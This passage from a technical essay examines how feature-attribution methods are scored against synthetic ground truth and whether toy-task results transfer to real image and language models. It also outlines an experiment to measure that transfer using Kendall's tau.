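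Attribution researchers have borrowed this advice, not always accurately. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* cites Riche and colleagues for its choice of similarity, KL and a score called AUC-Borji. Riche and colleagues used that name for shuffled AUC. The benchmark instead compares the important pixels with random locations in the same image, which is closer to the version of AUC that Riche and colleagues found redundant with similarity. On the silhouettes, however, the benchmark's AUC and similarity ranked the methods very differently. Scores that are redundant for gaze predictions may therefore not be redundant for attributions.

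Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018) resolve the conflict for gaze in a more principled way. A model predicts the probability that people will look at each spot, and the researcher uses those probabilities to derive, for each score, the map that should do best on it, so a good model can do well on all of them. Researchers can't use this solution for attribution, because there is no underlying event whose probabilities a method could predict.

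### What image benchmarks use

The February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues shows that divergences are rare in image benchmarks. Of the sixteen benchmarks, thirteen measure spatial alignment, for example by the mass inside a mask or the fraction of top-ranked pixels inside it. Only one compares distributions, and it uses EMD and similarity. The choice of score mostly follows from the form of g. In the review's table, all twelve benchmarks that define g as a mask measure alignment. This seems sensible, since a mask doesn't provide the exact shares that a divergence needs.

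The review found no consensus because different methods scored best on different benchmarks. This disagreement is little evidence about the scores themselves, since the benchmarks also differ in their images, networks and definitions of g, and any of these could change which method scores best.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see more agreement about which methods do badly, because some never come first, and they suggest that these methods may be unreliable. That inference is weak because many of the 32 methods appear in only one or two benchmarks. If each of the sixteen benchmarks has at most one winner, at least half of the methods could never have won, however good they were.

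### Which scores to report

The main score should depend on how much the researcher knows about g. If g is only a mask, the mass inside it is the most defensible choice. It should be reported with AUC or recall whenever the model is known to need every relevant feature, because mass alone would give D a perfect score. A researcher who still wants to use KL can report its two terms separately, so readers can ignore the one that depends on equal shares.

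If g is reliable as a ranking but not as exact shares, rank correlation is enough. If the shares themselves are well founded, for example because a researcher measured them on the model using the method's stated definition of removal, similarity gives the clearest summary. KL is worth adding when missing a feature would be a serious error. For images and time series, EMD can show whether misplaced weight is near the correct location.

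A similarity score, like a KL or JS score, has to be compared with the score of the uniform attribution. The uniform attribution's similarity is 0.5 in the XOR task but only 0.01 in an image where 1% of the pixels share the importance equally, so a similarity of 0.4 would be worse than uniform in the XOR task but much better in the image.

Researchers should also say which score they used to tune the methods, because the best settings for one score may not be the best for another. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does this well on small tetromino images. It tunes the methods once for EMD and once for mean squared error, and reports both scores and the mass outside the mask each time.

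When two reasonable scores disagree about which method is best, looking at the individual attributions is more useful than averaging the scores, which would hide the disagreement. A method that misses features needs a different fix from one that spreads credit too widely. Publishing the raw attributions would let other researchers examine them too, and compute any score the original study left out.

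## What toy results say about real models

People test attribution methods on toy tasks to learn how far to trust them on real models. Without further evidence about the real model, failing on a toy task doesn't show that a method is unreliable elsewhere, nor does passing show that it is safe to use.

### When a failure carries over

A method's failure on one network refutes the claim that it works on every network, but predicts failure on another network only if the same cause is present there.

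Hao's two pair-finding networks illustrate this. On the string "aacb", occlusion gave the a's no credit in the counting network because either one was enough. Ordinary text often repeats information, so the same failure should occur in trained models. In the automaton network, occlusion credited the irrelevant c because replacing it with a vector of zeros erased the network's memory. Researchers can use a few test inputs to check whether a trained network reacts the same way.

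Some causes of wrong attributions on synthetic tasks are easy to check for in real models. Software that approximates integrated gradients can miss a sudden jump in the output, as it would with AttributionLab's detector for orange. The attributions then sum to 0 although the output rose by 1. Anyone who runs integrated gradients on a trained network can compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(b), the change in output between the baseline b and the input x. If the two are close, the software hasn't missed a jump large enough to matter to the total.

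The size of a flaw's effect can also depend on the network. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had a mistake that caused a large error on a hand-built network but almost none on a trained one.

### When a pass carries over

Passing a toy task is good evidence that an attribution method works on a real model only if the toy task contains the difficulties of the real case. The task in which "touching" alone decides the label of a ten-word string has one cue, a short input, unrelated words and only one way to get the answer right.

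Real inputs are often much longer than toy ones, which can raise the KL divergence even when the method makes the same error on each word. Suppose a method gives each irrelevant word 1% of the score it gives the relevant one. In a ten-word string, the nine irrelevant words add up to 0.09 times the relevant word's score, so the relevant word's share of the total is 1/1.09 and the KL divergence is log 1.09, or 0.086. In a 10,000-word document, the irrelevant words add up to 99.99 times the relevant word's score, so the relevant word's share falls below 1% and the KL divergence rises to 4.615. This is an increase from 4% to 50% of the KL divergence of a uniform attribution.

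Real inputs are also redundant. A review may call a film touching, call it moving and mention that the writer cried, and removing any one of these may not change the model's output. Real features are also correlated. In the linear task from *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, LIME did well until the correlation between features became strong. The paper says there is "almost certainly a gap" between its datasets and real ones.

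Real networks also present internal difficulties, such as variables that share the same units, which is why Tracr's designers treat success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement. A real model often has several valid routes to an answer, and the researcher may have thought of only one.

If the toy task is easier than the real one in every respect, failing it is stronger evidence about how a method will do on the real task than passing it. A method that can't find the only cue in a short string is unlikely to find one of many in a long document.

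### Planted triggers in full-size networks

Planting a known dependency in an ordinary network is one way to get closer to the real case. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images, to "bullfrog" in the case of the smiley face. This kind of dependency is called a trojan, and the picture is its trigger. After fine-tuning, each of the four pasted triggers produced the intended wrong label on 92% to 98% of new images. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, although the network also contained eight trojans of other kinds.

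The success rates leave little doubt that the network uses the trigger, because adding it changes the prediction. Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each attribution and a mask of the trigger. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Five other methods, including the gradient, LIME and sampled Shapley values, did somewhat better than the detector on average.

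This failure is stronger evidence against the methods than one on a hand-built network, because the networks were ordinary and the dependency was easy to find. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and the trigger covered about 8% of the picture. A method that misses this trigger will probably miss subtler cues too.

Occlusion's success is harder to generalize. Occlusion covers an image one block at a time, and the triggers were also blocks. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and features that act together. The mask is also incomplete for some trojans. One trojan makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose when a strawberry is present, but the network was trained not to react to the strawberry in other images. The wolf is therefore part of the cause, but the mask leaves it out.

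The test also assumes that the engineer already has images containing the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown flaw usually doesn't have such images, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that attributions can find hidden trojans.

### Several routes to the same answer

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes similar intermediate tests for language models. The model has to work out a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new string, such as "x". Most of the examples fit two rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A single decisive example, in which "ttt" becomes "ttttt", shows that the rule is to add two.

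Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that only required looking up a value in the prompt. They kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. They then added up each method's attributions within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked first. With ten examples, a random choice would be right 10% of the time.

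They didn't use a divergence, but their measure implies a bound on one. If g puts all its weight on the decisive example and the scores are non-negative, a method that ranks that example first gives it at least a one-tenth share of the total score. The KL divergence is then at most log 10, or 2.303, which is the score of a uniform attribution. Ranking the decisive example first therefore guarantees only that the method does no worse than uniform.

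Erasure, a form of occlusion that removes one example at a time, generally did best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors it, since nobody can determine the rule without the decisive example. More surprisingly, erasure often failed. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, it ranked the decisive example first for 92% of questions in the letter-counting task, but for only 50% to 56% in the other four rule-finding tasks.

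To find out why, they removed the decisive example and looked at which rule the model fell back on. In three of those four tasks it chose the same rule at least 98% of the time. That rule was correct for half of the questions, and on those the model would have given the same answer anyway. Erasure should then find the decisive example on little more than half of the questions, which is what happened. In the letter-counting task the model had no such firm default, and erasure did well. (The fourth task fits less neatly, because the model chose its preferred rule only 68.5% of the time.)

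The answer key gives the decisive example full credit on every question. When the model's default answer is already right, the model may have ignored the example, or it may have used the example even though the default was enough, just as either true input is enough to make OR true. Erasure can't distinguish these cases, so a high KL on such questions is weak evidence that the attribution is wrong.

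The same problem arises in natural text. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested whether attribution methods find the word that determines the form of a verb. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the model has to choose "smile" over "smiles", and the answer key, which comes from a grammar parser, gives all the credit to the subject, "officers". But "love" is plural too, so a model could get the verb right by copying its form, and the key would then credit a word the model didn't rely on.

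Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 paragraphs by joining part of a story to a passage that answers a science question. A good attribution should favor the science passage. But a language model may well know the answer to their example question, where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, without reading anything. Their results are also doubtful because they report scores of up to 5.10 for their own method, although the score can't exceed 1. They define it as the attribution on relevant words in the science passage minus the attribution on the story, after rescaling the total to one.

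### Larger models and longer inputs

Even on the same toy task, an attribution method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Ye and colleagues found that gradient-based methods tended to do worse as models grew. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better on larger models, especially in two of the six tasks. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, so these trends may not continue in much larger ones.

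The simplest gradient method, which adds up the absolute slopes for each token, usually did best among the gradient-based methods, and integrated gradients did worst. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because integrated gradients also measures slopes at points between the blank input and the full prompt, which may no longer represent the same task. If so, the method should have similar trouble with other prompts that teach a task by example, including realistic ones. Changing the blank input from zeros to padding tokens made the results on Gemma-2-2B worse.

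When the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100, the gradient-based methods on Gemma-2-2B placed the decisive example in the top two about as often as before or more often, although the chance of doing so at random fell from 20% to 2%. But this measure depends only on rank, so a method can keep the decisive example near the top while giving it a much smaller share of the attribution, which makes the method's KL much worse.

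Length seems to matter more in *Attend or Perish*, by Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025). They wrote solver algorithms for six tasks, such as adding numbers and reversing a string. Each algorithm records which earlier tokens are needed to produce the next one, which gives a reference map for every step. They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters and trained another with the same architecture from scratch. To see which tokens each model drew on, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers, and measured the share of attention that fell on the necessary tokens.

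This share fell for both models in all six tasks on problems from outside the training range, many of which were longer. When the fine-tuned model reversed unfamiliar strings, the share averaged 0.046 for correct predictions and 0.024 for errors. Spiegel and colleagues conclude that the share strongly predicts a model's reliability.

Their own results make this hard to accept in general. In a task that translates symbols with a lookup table, the fine-tuned model was 100% accurate on familiar problems and had a share of 0.167, while the model trained from scratch was 4% accurate and had a share of 0.306. The less accurate model also had the larger share in long addition and long multiplication. Scored as an attribution, a share of 0.167 gives an average KL of at least log(1/0.167), or 1.79, even though the model made no mistakes on these problems. The model may have used other tokens, or rollout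 may have misrepresented what it used. Spiegel and colleagues point out that rollout leaves out the feedforward layers, and they don't compare it with other attribution methods.

### How rankings change between real models

Arras and colleagues compared attribution methods on about 29,000 natural sentences. Three of the methods divide up the model's output score. LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also passes credit back through them. ALTI-Logit traces contributions through the attention layers but not back through the feedforward ones. The table shows the share of positive attribution that fell on the verb's subject.

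| Method | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.342 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 0.266 |
| AttnLRP | 0.318 | 0.351 | 0.387 | 0.364 |
| Gradient | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| Gradient × input | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| Random scores | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The ranking of the methods is the same for the two GPT-2 models and the same for the two Llama models, but it differs a lot between the families. Kendall's τ is the fraction of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 within each family but only 0.2 between them. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components.

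Five methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the subject may not be the only word the models use. But if the ranking changes this much between two real models doing the same task, no single toy result can predict both rankings well. A toy result therefore needs a description of the kind of network it is meant to apply to.

The answer key can also distort results on natural text. According to Arras and colleagues, an earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT2-small in that benchmark, but they found 0.81 on the same measure.

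### The same methods on artificial and natural text

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) come closest to testing transfer directly in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They applied six attribution methods to two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, and looked for position bias and lexical bias. Position bias is a tendency to credit tokens because of where they are, and lexical bias is a tendency to credit particular words or punctuation marks.

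Kamp and colleagues made artificial texts from random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas, and gave them random labels. No position carried information about the label, so they expected each position to receive the highest attribution equally often across 1,000 test sequences. They measured how far the results departed from this uniform distribution with the JS distance, normally the square root of the JS divergence in base-two logarithms. This is a rare case of scoring attribution methods with JS against a known answer, although the answer applies to a whole set of attributions, not to each one.

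The gradient had the most position bias in five of the six combinations of dataset and model. Its largest Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.66, on ModernBERT with periods and commas, where LIME's was 0.07. The corresponding divergences are about 0.302 and 0.003 nats.

For the natural text, the classifiers learned to recognize sentences about causes and effects. Each input joined three sentences of the same kind, and the test included all six orders of each set. If one sentence in a set has the strongest signal, it should receive the highest attribution whether it comes first, second or last, so the expected distribution of the highest attribution over the three positions is again uniform.

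On both the artificial data and the causal texts, BERT's attributions leaned towards the end of the input, and the method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased. But the most biased method changed between the two. On the causal texts, it was integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT. On the artificial data, integrated gradients had the lowest position bias for BERT, or tied for the lowest, in all three datasets. Choosing a method for BERT by its position bias on the artificial data could therefore have led to the most biased one for the causal texts.

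Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. This is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to uniform, the one farthest from uniform will also tend to be farthest from the others.

The two tests also differed in ways other than the text. The first covered 20 token positions and the second three sentence positions. The models trained on random labels did no better than guessing, while those trained on the causal texts were almost perfect. When Kamp and colleagues removed the top-ranked token from texts in one of the artificial datasets, the output barely changed on average. There may have been almost nothing to attribute, in which case noise decided which token ranked first.

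### Why a ranking on real models is hard to get

A limited search found no study that correlates the rankings of attribution methods on synthetic tasks with their rankings on real models. Results from other fields are mixed. *SPBench* (2026), a benchmark for cleaning up seismic recordings, reports a Kendall's τ between synthetic and field rankings of 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling in missing data and 0.38 for suppressing surface waves. The top three methods for filling in missing data were completely different in the two settings. In contrast, *GraphUniverse* (2025) finds strong positive correlations between the rankings of graph models on synthetic and real data. It excludes the baseline models because they artificially inflate the correlation.

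The main obstacle for attribution is that nobody knows the correct attributions for the real model. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe three mistakes people make when they try to evaluate methods without them.

The first is to use human judgment as the correct attribution. Ju and colleagues trained a model on a multiple-choice reading test and then deleted the questions. The model kept the same answer 64% of the time. A faithful attribution for this model might give the question little credit, but people would mark it as wrong because they need the question to choose an answer.

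The second is to use one attribution method to judge another, as deletion tests do when they measure importance by removing words. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a film-review classifier. When the test deleted the top-ranked words, the method that deletes single words came first. When the test replaced those words with likely alternatives, the method that makes the same kind of replacement came first. The third method came last in both tests, but it came first when the test replaced the unimportant words with padding, as that method does. Han and colleagues found a similar result when they switched from zeros to noise.

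The third is to assume that similar inputs deserve similar attributions. To test this, Ju and colleagues built a model in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. They then reworded the reviews slightly without changing the prediction. After changes to about 10% of the words, 31.8% of reviews had a version in which the model selected none of the original words, even counting synonyms as matches. An attribution method that gave very different answers for the two versions could well be right. (The first part still reads the whole review, so the selected words aren't the only ones with an influence.)

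*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* recommends developing methods on synthetic data and then testing them with people on real data. Such trials can show whether an attribution helps someone do a task, but not whether it is faithful, because people may find a plausible attribution more helpful than a faithful one.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

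Planted dependencies offer a way around the obstacle, because they provide a partial answer key for an ordinary network. A study of transfer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one question, such as how much the output changes when a given part of the input is absent, and use it to define g for every model.
2. Train several full-size networks from different families on natural data with planted cues, include inputs with missing parts in the training, and confirm by intervention that the networks use the cues.
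3. Run the same methods, with the same settings, on these networks and on a set of toy tasks.
4. Score every attribution in the same way, relative to the uniform attribution, and compute Kendall's τ between the toy ranking and each real one.
5. Compute τ between retrained copies of each real network, and between networks from different families.

The last step shows how high a correlation one could hope for. A τ of 0.5 between the toy and a real network would be disappointing if τ between retrained copies were 0.95, but impressive if τ between different families were only 0.2.

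The study would need many methods. If two rankings of n methods are unrelated, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

If two rankings were unrelated, Kendall's τ between them would have a standard deviation of 0.41 for five methods and 0.19 for sixteen. With sixteen methods, τ would have to exceed about 0.36 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Adding close relatives of the same method wouldn't help much, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Baselines such as edge detectors and random scores should be left out of the correlation because they can inflate it, as they did in *GraphUniverse*.

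The researcher could then make the toy harder one change at a time, such as by repeating the cue, correlating the features or lengthening the input. If repeating the cue raised τ from 0.2 to 0.6 and lengthening the input made no difference, toy benchmarks would most need to include redundancy. Even a high τ would only justify choosing one method over another, because all the methods could keep their order and still do worse than a uniform attribution on the real networks. The study would therefore have to report the scores as well as the ranks.
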